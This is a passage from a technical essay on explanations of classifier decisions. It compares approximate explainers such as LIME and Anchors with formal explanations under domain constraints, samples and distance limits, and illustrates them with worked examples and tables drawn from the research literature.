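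More sampling makes the estimate more precise but seldom turns it into a proof. If one of the 1,024 inputs is a counterexample, 1,000 random draws will miss it 38% of the time. A program could easily try all 1,024, but with 30 free features there would be more than a billion inputs.

The Anchors paper also acknowledges that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input, which is a version of what happened to Bessie and Clive. It describes such conflicts as unlikely, and their frequency is limited when the precision of both anchors is measured over the same distribution. Any input that satisfies both anchors must be an exception to at least one of them. If both have 95% precision, the overlap is at most 5% of the inputs that satisfy the first plus 5% of those that satisfy the second.

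### The case for describing typical behaviour

These tools remain in wide use. In the November 2026 version of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe local post-hoc methods, which include all three tools, as the most prominent way to obtain an explanation. Cresswell (2025) chose LIME as the one method to represent explainability in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*.

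Fast approximate explainers need only a model's outputs, so a developer can apply them to a commercial system through its ordinary interface, or replace one model with another without changing the explainer. The Anchors paper uses the same search on boosted trees, a translation system and a network that answers questions about pictures. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, however, Anchors has to divide continuous features into ranges, can fail to find a rule when the precision requirement is too strict, and needs extensive sampling to validate its rules.

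Approximate explanations are also usually short. LIME shows at most K features, and the rules in the Anchors user study had between one and five conditions. An explanation that must hold everywhere needs enough conditions to exclude every exception, however rare. The shortest proven explanation for the Republican congressman in the previous section listed nine of his 16 votes. A two-condition rule with 99% precision might give a reader a better sense of how the model usually behaves. But approximate rules are not always short. For a census record just above the model's decision boundary, Anchors returned nine conditions out of a possible twelve.

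A small study offers some evidence that people can use these rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had studied machine learning to predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the census data, after seeing one explanation, students with an anchor answered 43% of the questions and got all of them right, while students with a LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of them right. The anchors made it clearer when an explanation did not apply. After a second explanation, though, the LIME group was slightly more accurate on this data set, at 90% against 87%.

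The defence is most convincing when the user is a developer looking for faults. In one of the LIME paper's examples, a classifier that separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy fell to 57% on web pages about the same two subjects.

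"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately poor classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The participants needed only a suspicion worth checking, not a proof about every possible image. A developer could then test the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow.

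The argument from typical behaviour is weaker for images. To explain why a network had recognised a beagle, Anchors kept parts of the dog and pasted other pictures over the rest, producing dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies. The paper describes this distribution as "quite unrealistic". A precision of 95% on such pictures is weak evidence of precision on typical photographs, and an explainer that uses them still has the problem of impossible inputs.

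Approximate explainers can also help check for discrimination. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that LIME and SHAP help developers and users assess whether features such as gender or race unduly affected a decision. Cresswell points out that an explanation can conceal a model's reliance on sensitive attributes, and that explanations may be less faithful for some groups than for others. A low score for race is therefore not enough to rule out discrimination, though a high score is a good reason to investigate.

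### Idealisation in science and in explanations

Some philosophers defend approximate explanations by comparing them with scientific models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to the charge that LIME only rationalises a model's decisions, because its linear model computes a different function from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. He accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law relies on an idealisation, the deliberate falsehood that molecules do not interact, yet it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Fleisher argues that LIME's idealisations help in the same way, by making the model simple enough to follow, marking some features as unimportant, and drawing attention to the pattern that matters.

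Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false idealisation can still be good, but asks what separates good idealisations from deceptive ones. Her example of a bad one comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This placed too much of the blame on farms. The gas law, by contrast, distorts something that makes almost no difference under the conditions where people use it.

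Sullivan proposes several tests of whether an explainer has distorted only what makes no difference. One of them, elimination, removes the features that the explainer treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still makes the same decision. Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means giving it other values. If those can be any values in its domain, elimination tests whether the remaining features are a sufficient set over all of F. If they come from a sample, it is a weaker test, like the one Anchors performs. The comparison with science therefore does not settle which inputs an explanation should cover.

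A probabilistic version of the test requires the explanation to be right only with a certain probability. Sullivan thinks this could suit debugging a model or reducing its bias, but notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing as idealisations, but says they might succeed under a different standard or as part of a set of complementary explanations.

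Developers can allow for the limits of an approximate explanation more easily than the people affected by decisions can. A physicist knows that the gas law is inaccurate at high pressure and can switch to a better equation. A developer using Anchors knows the perturbation distribution and can run more queries. Clive receives only the sentence about his age and income, and does not know that it has exceptions or how the bank estimated their frequency. Fleisher claims, in the conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI*, that idealisations like LIME's promote understanding among non-technical people affected by a system. That is plausible if those people know they are looking at an idealisation. Sullivan makes this a condition of success, requiring that users "acknowledge the limited scope of explanations".

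The bank could meet part of this condition by telling Clive that the model refused 96% of a sample of past applicants who matched him on age and income. That statement could be true despite Bessie's approval. But it would also show that the explanation is incomplete, because if the model approved the other 4%, something else about Clive helped to produce his refusal, and the bank has not told him what. The idealisation defence therefore justifies a general description of how the model treats people like Clive, but it does not make that description a full explanation of his case.

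*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) asks why people are so sceptical of these methods when they accept that human experts often cannot explain their own performance. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete explanations before using a model, but it is weaker support for presenting an incomplete explanation to Clive as complete.

### How much an explanation rules out

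Günther and colleagues ask what someone can deduce from an explanation. The user starts with a class of models that might have made the decision. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, it reduces the number of ways the remaining models can label that sample. They prove that anchors and SHAP scores are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, but are informative when the tree's depth is small.

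An anchor with 95% precision on continuous features does not rule out any labelling of a finite sample of inputs. A deep enough tree can draw a tiny box around each input and give it any label. The boxes contain almost no probability, so adjusting the tree's other regions can keep the precision at exactly 95%. A precision of exactly 100% would be informative, because the tree could then have no box with the opposite label inside the anchor's region.

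This standard is demanding because it counts the labellings that remain possible and ignores how probable they are. Someone predicting the label of the next matching input from the same distribution still learns something valuable from a 95% rule. Günther and colleagues say that their negative result may not be a big problem for exploratory analysis or debugging, but that it matters in legal and safety-critical settings. They also cite 2026 work by Freiesleben and co-authors, which found post-hoc explanations insufficient for contesting an algorithmic decision.

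### What an outsider can check

The argument so far has assumed that the company reports its explanations honestly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, drop that assumption. They consider an auditor, perhaps a group of customers pooling their records, who sees a random sample of n inputs with the model's prediction and the company's explanation for each. The auditor cannot choose the inputs, query the model further or inspect its weights.

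In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple classifier meant to match the model there. For an anchor, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the simple classifier always gives the same answer. The explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many customers received an explanation with a local loss of γ or more, where γ is a chosen threshold.

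To check an explanation, the auditor needs to see other customers in its region. If the region contains 10% of customers, a sample of 1,000 will include about 100 of them. If it contains one customer in a million, finding 100 will take a sample of about 100 million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write λ for the share of the data in the smallest region and prove that, for any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer that defeat it whenever

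n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances for error in the auditor's estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With a sample no larger than this, the estimate has at least a one-third chance of being wrong. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, γ to be below 1/3, and λ to be smaller than the square of one of the tolerances. It also requires, roughly, that at least one feature in the data varies continuously, so it does not cover the admissions example. A matching result gives a method that succeeds with a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

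Small regions can be unavoidable. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball around it either is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 20 dimensions, that share is less than one input in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that LIME and Anchors have similar problems with images, but that anchors for tables with few features can be auditable. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores do not define a region.

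The result weakens one part of the case for heuristic explainers. A company needs only query access to produce an explanation, but a customer without that access may have no way to check it. Proofs have the same problem, because an abductive explanation that fixes several continuous features at exact values may match no other customer, and an outsider has to trust that the company gave the reasoner the right model. But a single case like Bessie's is enough to refute a claim without exceptions, while it wouldn't refute a 95% rule.

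Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a partial alternative that keeps the weights secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which prevents it from substituting another model later. It then proves that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model, using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The random samples depend partly on a public number, so the company cannot simply pick the ones that produce a convenient explanation. A customer can then be confident that LIME produced the explanation for that model, although LIME's linear approximation may still describe the model poorly.

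## The case for ruling out impossible inputs

Some researchers have proposed keeping the proof but removing impossible inputs from U, so that explanations don't contain conditions that only exclude those inputs. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) gives the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Over F, the explanation for a classifier's decision may have to be "the patient received drug A and did not receive drug B", because the classifier would decide differently for an imaginary patient who had received both. No real patient has received both, so "the patient received drug A" is enough.

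### Definitions with constraints

Let φ stand for the domain constraints, with φ(x) true if the input x satisfies all of them. U is then the part of F where φ is true. Yu and colleagues define both kinds of explanation for this smaller domain. A set of features X is sufficient for κ(v) under φ if

for every x in F: if φ(x) is true and xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v),

and it is an abductive explanation under φ if no proper subset is also sufficient. A set Y is a contrastive explanation under φ if

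there is an x in F such that φ(x) is true, xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

and if no proper subset of Y has this property. The instance itself has to satisfy φ. If it did not, fixing all its values would leave no possible input to check, and the full set of features would count as sufficient for any prediction at all.

The proof that a set sufficient over F stays sufficient over any smaller domain takes two lines:

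Suppose S is sufficient over F, and take any x in U that agrees with v on S. Since x is also in F, κ(x) = κ(v), so S is sufficient over U.

Some features in S may no longer be necessary on U, and the deletion algorithm can remove them. Every abductive explanation over F therefore contains at least one under φ, which may be smaller. Contrastive explanations may instead get larger. An altered input that satisfies φ is also a point of F, so every contrastive explanation under φ contains one over F. The hitting-set duality between the two kinds of explanation still holds.

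With constraints, the bank still cannot truthfully give Bessie and Clive the same sufficient reasons for opposite decisions, as long as both of them satisfy φ. Cooper and Amgoud call this property coherence and prove that constrained explanations have it.

Gorji and Rubin arrived at their definition by treating the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, similarly suggest assigning those inputs a "don't care" class. The reasoner can treat every impossible input as having the same prediction as the instance being explained, so none can be a counterexample. Existing algorithms then work unchanged. Gorji and Rubin showed that the constrained problem is no harder than the unconstrained one, apart from a translation step that takes polynomial time for suitable encodings.

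Giving impossible inputs the opposite prediction makes explanations much longer. Gorji and Rubin show this with a decision tree that predicts recovery after a head injury. The data record each patient's age group, for instance, in seven yes/no columns, one for each group. With the other variables, there are 31 columns and 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) combinations of values. Only 161,280 of these, or about one in 13,000, give the patient exactly one age group, one eye score and so on.

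For one patient, the tree's branch tests five conditions. The only abductive explanation over F has four, including "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". The constraints also allow an explanation with three conditions, which replaces those two with "in age group 1". If impossible inputs count as having the opposite prediction, the explanation has to fix all 25 columns that encode categories.

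Gorji and Rubin also compared explanations for 5,440 possible patients whose shortest explanations had at least three conditions. The share that needed five conditions was 44% over F and 7% under the constraints. These patients were a small minority of the 109,120 possible patients who received the favourable prediction, most of whom had a shorter explanation.

Constraints of this kind are hard to dispute because they follow from how the analyst stored the data. For example, nobody belongs to two age groups at once. Constraints about people's lives are less certain.

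### A decision list with one constraint, then two

Yu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision list, a series of rules that the model tries in order:

- If the person is married, predict a high income.
- Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
- Otherwise, predict a high income.

The instance is a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "Not-in-family", and the list predicts a low income for him. His abductive explanation over F consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. Changing any one of these can reverse the prediction, so each is also a contrastive explanation by itself.

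Yu and colleagues then add the constraint that every man who is not in a family is separated. Marital status drops out of the abductive explanation, because the man's sex and relationship now guarantee that he isn't married. It also stops being a contrastive explanation, because changing only his status to "Married" would produce a married man who is not in a family, which the constraint rules out.

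For the same constraint, Yu and colleagues give {Status, Relationship} as a contrastive explanation. But this pair is not minimal, because changing only the relationship to "Husband" produces a high prediction. The altered record describes a separated husband, which is contradictory but doesn't violate the only constraint applied. The pair becomes minimal if φ also includes a rule from elsewhere in the paper, that every husband is married.

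| Constraints | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| Men not in a family are separated | {Relationship, Sex} | {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| The same, and husbands are married | {Relationship, Sex}, {Status, Sex} | {Status, Relationship}, {Sex} |

Constraints are easy to leave out, as this example shows. A missing constraint at worst adds unnecessary features to an abductive explanation. It matters more for contrastive explanations, because the suggested change may lead only to a person who could not exist.

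A false constraint is worse for abductive explanations, because it removes real people from U and the explanation may be wrong about them. The constraint in this example is doubtful, because a census might record a married man who lives apart from his wife as not in a family. He would match "male and not in a family", which is supposed to guarantee a low prediction, but the list would predict a high income for him.

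### Mining constraints from data

Constraints can come from users. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) presents REASONX, a tool that lets users state what they know as linear constraints on the features. REASONX explains decision trees, including trees trained to imitate another model.

Yu and colleagues extract constraints automatically from the training data. Their program deletes the column the classifier is meant to predict, picks one of the remaining features, and treats one of its values as a class to predict from the other features. It repeats this for every value of every remaining feature. In the six-row census extract, for example, everyone who is married and male is a husband, so the program can produce the rule "if married and male, then husband".

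The rules are found with a MaxSAT solver, a variant of a SAT solver. It satisfies all the compulsory conditions and as many of the optional ones as possible, which here means finding short rules. Each rule has to agree with every row of the training data and contain no unnecessary condition. The program also keeps only one of any set of logically equivalent rules, such as "if married and male, then husband" and "if male and not a husband, then not married".

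Yu and colleagues tested the method on 24 public data sets, from which they made 62 versions by dividing the numerical features into different numbers of intervals. On 59 of these versions, the program finished within 30 seconds. It found an average of 2,116 rules per version, and the average rule was correct for 99.08% of the rows held back for testing.

That figure is the accuracy of a single rule, and failures add up across rules. The average rule fails on 0.92% of unseen rows, so if a data set had 2,116 such rules, an unseen row would break about 19 of them on average. The failures might be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but any row that breaks even one rule is outside U, so the proof doesn't cover it. The people most likely to be left out are those with rare combinations of characteristics, who may also have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

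Mining more rules makes this problem worse. If the program found every rule of any length that fitted the training data, the rules would exclude every combination absent from that data, and U would contain only the training sample. Yu and colleagues usually limit the rules to five conditions, mainly to avoid extracting rules that never shorten an explanation. They also suggest discarding rules that do badly on held-out data.

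Their other safeguard is to report which rules an explanation depends on. The program finds them by running the deletion algorithm on the rules instead of the features. In the decision-list example, it would report that "male and not in a family" depends on the rule that all such men are separated. A reader who knew of an exception could then reject the explanation.

### How much shorter the explanations become

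Yu and colleagues computed explanations for decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks (whose weights take only two values). For each test input, they recorded the number of features in the smallest abductive explanation with and without the mined rules. The table gives the averages. *Compas* and *recidivism* are datasets about reoffending, and *lending* is about loans.

| Data set | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
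|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| *compas* | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| *lending* | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| *recidivism* | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

On the census data, the rules roughly halved the length of explanations for decision lists and removed 60% of the features from explanations for binarized networks. On the loan data, they removed only 10% of the features from explanations for boosted trees, but those explanations already averaged about two features. Across all the data sets, the largest reductions for individual inputs were from 17 features to 2.

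The smallest contrastive explanations grew. On the census data, their average size rose from 1.00 to 1.60 features for decision lists, from 1.10 to 2.13 for boosted trees, and from 1.40 to 2.15 for binarized networks. Some grew from one feature to 14 or 15. Since this size is also the distance to the nearest adversarial example, many of the closest adversarial examples in F must break at least one mined rule. The rules also raise the measured correctness of heuristic explanations by removing some of their counterexamples.

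The shorter explanations are easier to read, but they hold only for inputs that satisfy the mined rules. A bank that gives Clive the shorter version should also tell him which rules it relies on, and listing them may add back some of the length.

### Whether the explanation describes the model or the data

Some explanations under constraints are correct but strange. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a classifier takes a majority vote of three yes/no features, a, b and c. The instance is (1, 1, 0), so the vote passes two to one. Over the whole feature space F, the only abductive explanation is {a, b}, the two votes in favour.

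Now suppose that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Then the vote passes on every possible input where c = 0, so {c} is an abductive explanation, meaning that the vote passed because c voted against it.

This would be useful to someone who could see only c's vote and wanted to predict the result. It is misleading as an account of what the classifier did, because a vote against can never help a motion to pass. The classifier counted two votes in favour, and we can infer something about them from c's vote only because of the constraint. Sufficiency over F depends only on the classifier, but under φ it also depends on which inputs can occur, so an explanation may mostly describe the population.

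Cooper and Amgoud give an even clearer case, in which the explanation is based on a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Their classifier outputs 1 exactly when f₁ is 0. If the input f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 is impossible, then f₂ = 0 implies f₁ = 0, and the classifier outputs 1. For the instance (0, 0), "f₂ was 0" is therefore an abductive explanation under this constraint.

This matters when someone is looking for discrimination. If a model bases its decision only on sex, and there is a constraint that every husband is male, then "he is a husband" is enough to guarantee the prediction for a husband. A program that stops after one explanation could return that one, which doesn't include sex. Over F, the only explanation would be "he is male".

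Gorji and Rubin's study of tic-tac-toe shows how easily people can confuse the model with the data. They trained a decision tree on a data set of finished games to predict whether X has three in a row. On the board they chose, X fills the top row and O has the two bottom corners. They then added the constraint that X moves first and the players take turns. One resulting explanation doesn't mention the winning row, only that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and the bottom-right square holds an O.

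Gorji and Rubin defend this explanation by arguing that O could not have won, and that a game with empty squares could not have been a draw. But this argument is about tic-tac-toe, while the explanation is about a decision tree that was wrong on 7% of its test boards. They also assume that the game is over, which the constraint does not require. A board with only an X in the top left and an O in the bottom right satisfies the constraint and matches the explanation, so the tree must predict a win for X on that board too, although only two moves have been made.

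Constraints can also make an explanation more informative about the model. In another example from Yu and colleagues, the classifier outputs whether a + b + c is odd or even, and the constraint is that a always equals b. The sum a + b is then always even, so c alone determines the result. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the explanation over F lists all three features, while {c} is enough under the constraint. Someone who wants to know which features make a difference among real inputs would probably prefer the shorter explanation, even though the classifier adds all three numbers.

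### Preferring explanations that cover more inputs

Constraints shorten explanations but can also increase their number. In an earlier version of their paper, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), Gorji and Rubin counted eight abductive explanations over F for the tic-tac-toe board. The count rose to 11 when they ruled out squares containing both an X and an O, and to 46 when they also required the players to take turns.

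Cooper and Amgoud argue that many of these extra explanations are redundant. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts positive for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, under the constraint that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "she is a woman" and "she is pregnant" are abductive explanations. The second is redundant because everyone it applies to is a woman, so the first already covers them.

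The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose a classifier only checks whether a student passed the year, and students pass the year exactly when they pass at least 10 of their 20 modules. For a student who passed everything, any 10 modules form an abductive explanation under this constraint. That gives 184,756 explanations, in addition to the obvious one that the student passed the year.

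To remove the redundant explanations, Cooper and Amgoud compare the possible inputs that each one covers. The coverage of a set of feature values E is

cov(E) = the set of inputs in U that match E.

A coverage-based explanation is a set of the instance's values that is sufficient on U, where no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. In the examples above, this leaves "she is a woman" and "the student passed the year". It also removes {c}, the strange explanation of the majority vote, because the only possible input with c = 0 is one of three with a = 1, and all three pass. The remaining explanations are {a} and {b}.

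Two further versions of the definition remove redundancy. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no unnecessary features. If several minimal explanations cover exactly the same inputs, the preferred version keeps only one of them.

Cooper and Amgoud say that coverage can detect accidental correlations between features and decisions. It does so when the feature the model ignores is more specific than the one it uses, as in their examples, but fails when the ignored feature is more general. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a mortgage or a car loan and ignore a third column, "has debt", which is "yes" in the database exactly when either of the other two is. For an applicant with both loans, "has a mortgage" and "has a car loan" are each enough for the refusal. But "has debt" covers everyone with either loan, which is more people than either of those features covers alone,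 so it is the only minimal coverage-based explanation.

Wider coverage can also mean a longer explanation. For the patient with a head injury, "not in age group 6 or 7" applies to more people than "in age group 1", but it takes two conditions instead of one. A coverage-based explainer would discard the shorter explanation. Gorji and Rubin rejected a similar requirement in 2021 for this reason, so they reported both explanations.

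Comparing coverage is also harder computationally. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient over F is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and a SAT solver can be used for this directly. To check that an explanation has the widest coverage, a program has to show that for every set that would cover more, there is a possible input on which that set fails. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than those a SAT solver handles, because each involves a "for every" followed by a "there is".

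Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm for finding a coverage-based explanation starts with any sufficient set and looks for another that covers more. If it finds one, it switches to that set and searches again. With n features, it needs at most n of these searches, each harder than an ordinary call to a SAT solver. Making the result minimal takes up to 2n ordinary calls. They also give a version that checks only a sample of inputs, which needs much less computation but loses coherence.

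### Sampling only possible inputs

Heuristic explainers can use constraints too. If they sample unrealistic inputs, their results partly reflect the model's behaviour on inputs for which nobody will use it, and that may be quite different from its behaviour on real cases. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, modified LIME to avoid this. Their tool, CLIME, takes a logical formula from the user and draws altered copies only from the inputs that satisfy it, with equal or nearly equal probability. It then fits a linear model, as LIME does.

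CLIME also estimates the explanation's fidelity. Among all inputs that satisfy the formula, this is the share for which the linear model and the original model predict the same class. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If the fidelity is above a chosen threshold, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Like Anchors, CLIME only estimates how common exceptions are, but it does so over a domain the user specifies.

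Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME on models that predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. One of the constraints was that if the bank has never contacted a client, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the result of that contact unknown. Average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with them, so excluding impossible clients did not make the linear models more faithful. The two scores are hard to compare, though, because they cover different sets of inputs.

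Fidelity rose to 0.98 when the user also restricted the sample to clients whom the bank had never contacted, because a linear model fit this narrower group better. The explanations also became more useful. Without constraints, they often cited details of previous contacts, which are the same for every client in this group, and the constraints eliminated those references. A similar restriction on the census data raised fidelity from 0.68 to 0.98.

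One bank constraint, which Shrotri and colleagues took from earlier work, requires students to be unmarried and under 35. Some students are married and 35 or older, so hand-written rules can exclude real clients just as mined rules can.

Images are harder to constrain. Shrotri and colleagues suggest requiring at least a certain number of superpixels to remain visible, which would exclude nearly blank pictures but still allow a picture of a dog with its head greyed out. Excluding everything that doesn't look like a photograph would require defining what photographs look like, which is impractical with a list of logical rules.

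## Guarantees over a sample, a neighbourhood or a probability distribution

Rules about what can occur are one way to narrow U. An explainer can also restrict its guarantee to a finite sample of inputs or to inputs near the instance, or guarantee only that the prediction will probably stay the same. Researchers have tried all three, mainly because proofs over F can be slow to find and tend to produce long explanations. These weaker guarantees can still be proved.

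### Checking every input in a sample

For a sample-based explanation, U is a table of inputs whose predictions are known. A set of features is sufficient if every row that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction. Cooper and Amgoud proposed this version in their paper on constraints, and note that it amounts to an artificial constraint that only the rows of the table can occur. The explainer can verify a claim by checking the rows of the table, so it needs no reasoner and no access to the model's internals.

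*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives an example of how such an explanation can fail. The example has four yes/no features, x₁ to x₄, so there are 16 possible inputs, but the sample contains only seven of them. In the table below, each input is written as four digits, one per feature.

| | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven sampled inputs | 1000, 1100, 1111 | 0000, 0010, 0011, 0110 |
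| The other nine | 0101, 0111, 1101, 1110 | 0001, 0100, 1001, 1010, 1011 |

The instance is 1111. In the sample, {x₁} is an abductive explanation because every row with x₁ = 1 has class 1. The set {x₂, x₄} is also an abductive explanation in the sample. Over all 16 inputs, the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}. The explanation "x₁ was 1" was wrong because 1001, 1010 and 1011 also have x₁ = 1 but belong to class 0.

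Nothing in the sample showed which explanation would fail. The false one, {x₁}, had more support. Three rows matched it, all with the right class, while only the instance itself matched {x₂, x₄}.

The seven rows don't determine which model they came from. Marques-Silva and colleagues also trained a decision tree on them, and the tree tests only x₁. For the tree, {x₁} is correct on all of F and {x₂, x₄} is wrong, since the tree puts 0101 in class 0. The seven rows agree with both the tree and the full table, so both explanations hold on them, although each is false for one of the two. This matters when the labels come from a data set instead of a model's outputs, because the explanation is then about the data, and a model trained on that data may behave differently on other inputs.

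Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based abductive explanations "optimistic", because any new row might be a counterexample. For a contrastive explanation, a new row might instead show that some of its features are unnecessary. The seven rows give the contrastive explanations {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}. Adding the row 1011 shows that changing x₂ alone is enough to change the class, so {x₁, x₂} is no longer minimal. Changing both features can still change the class, because the row that showed this is still in the table.

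Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. It classifies a mouse as a mammal, with the explanation that mice feed their young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal, with the explanation that eagles lay eggs. Both explanations can be correct on a sample without a platypus, which feeds its young milk and lays eggs. Similarly, a bank that leaves Bessie out of its sample could still give Clive an explanation that matches her.

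### An algorithm for tables

The algorithm in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* first compares the instance with each row that has a different class, and lists the features on which the two differ. An explanation must include at least one feature from each list, or it would also match the row that produced the list. For the seven-row sample, the minimal lists are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}.

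The algorithm then tries to drop each feature in turn, tracking how many features from each list remain in the explanation. If dropping a feature reduces any count to zero, the algorithm restores the feature and the counts.

| Feature to drop | Count for {x₁, x₂} | Count for {x₁, x₄} | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 2 | |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | Drop x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | Keep x₂ |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | Drop x₃ |
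| x₄ | 1 | 0 | Keep x₄ |

This order returns {x₂, x₄}, which happens to be correct over all 16 inputs. Trying the features in the order x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁ returns {x₁}, which is not correct over all of them.

With m features and n rows, the running time is proportional to mn, because each feature requires only one pass down a column. Cooper and Amgoud's earlier method rechecks the whole remaining explanation against the table for each feature, which takes time proportional to m²n.

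The lists also make some harder questions easy to answer. A feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in one of the minimal lists, so an auditor can quickly check whether any explanation of a decision on that sample uses gender. Listing all the abductive explanations can still take exponential time. For example, if the minimal lists are m/2 separate pairs of features, there are 2^(m/2) explanations, one for each way to choose a feature from every pair.

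Marques-Silva and colleagues timed their algorithms on 30 real data sets with 10 to 250 features and 1,000 to more than a million rows. They explained ten random instances from each and reported the average times. On the slowest data set, finding one contrastive explanation took 16.3 seconds, but finding all of them took almost nine hours. The full list took more than 250 seconds on only seven data sets. Given that list, the program found one abductive explanation in at most 71.3 seconds and 10,000 of them in at most 139.2 seconds. Finding a shortest explanation is NP-hard in general, but here it took at most 66.8 seconds.

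The explanations in these experiments were for the labels in the data sets, not the predictions of trained models. The experiments measured only speed, not how often an explanation held on rows outside the sample. A simple way to test this would be to randomly draw 300 new inputs that match an explanation. If all of them have the prediction it explains, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of matching inputs are exceptions. The rows used to produce the explanation can't provide this evidence, because the algorithm chose an explanation that had no exceptions among them.

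### Staying close to the instance

A distance-restricted explanation covers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every x in F: if ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The subscript p indicates the distance measure. Hamming distance (p = 0) counts the features that differ, Manhattan distance (p = 1) adds up the sizes of the changes, Euclidean distance (p = 2) is the straight-line distance, and Chebyshev distance (p = ∞) is the size of the largest single change.

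If the classifier has no adversarial example within distance ε of v, it is called ε-robust at v, and the empty set is sufficient. The link to adversarial examples described earlier also lets explainers use tools built to search for adversarial examples, which has allowed them to handle larger neural networks.

In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) use an example with three real-valued features. The classifier predicts 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), with prediction 1. They point out that adversarial examples exist at a Manhattan distance of 1, with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. Applying the definition at other distances gives the following abductive explanations.

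| ε | Manhattan distance | Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The empty set | {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} |
| 1 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| 1.5 | {x₁} | {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} |
| No limit | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

All of these are correct for the same model and instance. If ε is small enough, the model is robust and there is nothing to explain. If there is no limit, U is all of F and the explanation lists every feature. Between these extremes, the explanation depends on how the user measures distance. At ε = 1.5, Chebyshev distance lets x₂ and x₃ both rise by 1.5, which raises their sum to 5 and changes the prediction. Manhattan distance limits their combined change to 1.5, so their sum can't exceed 3.5.

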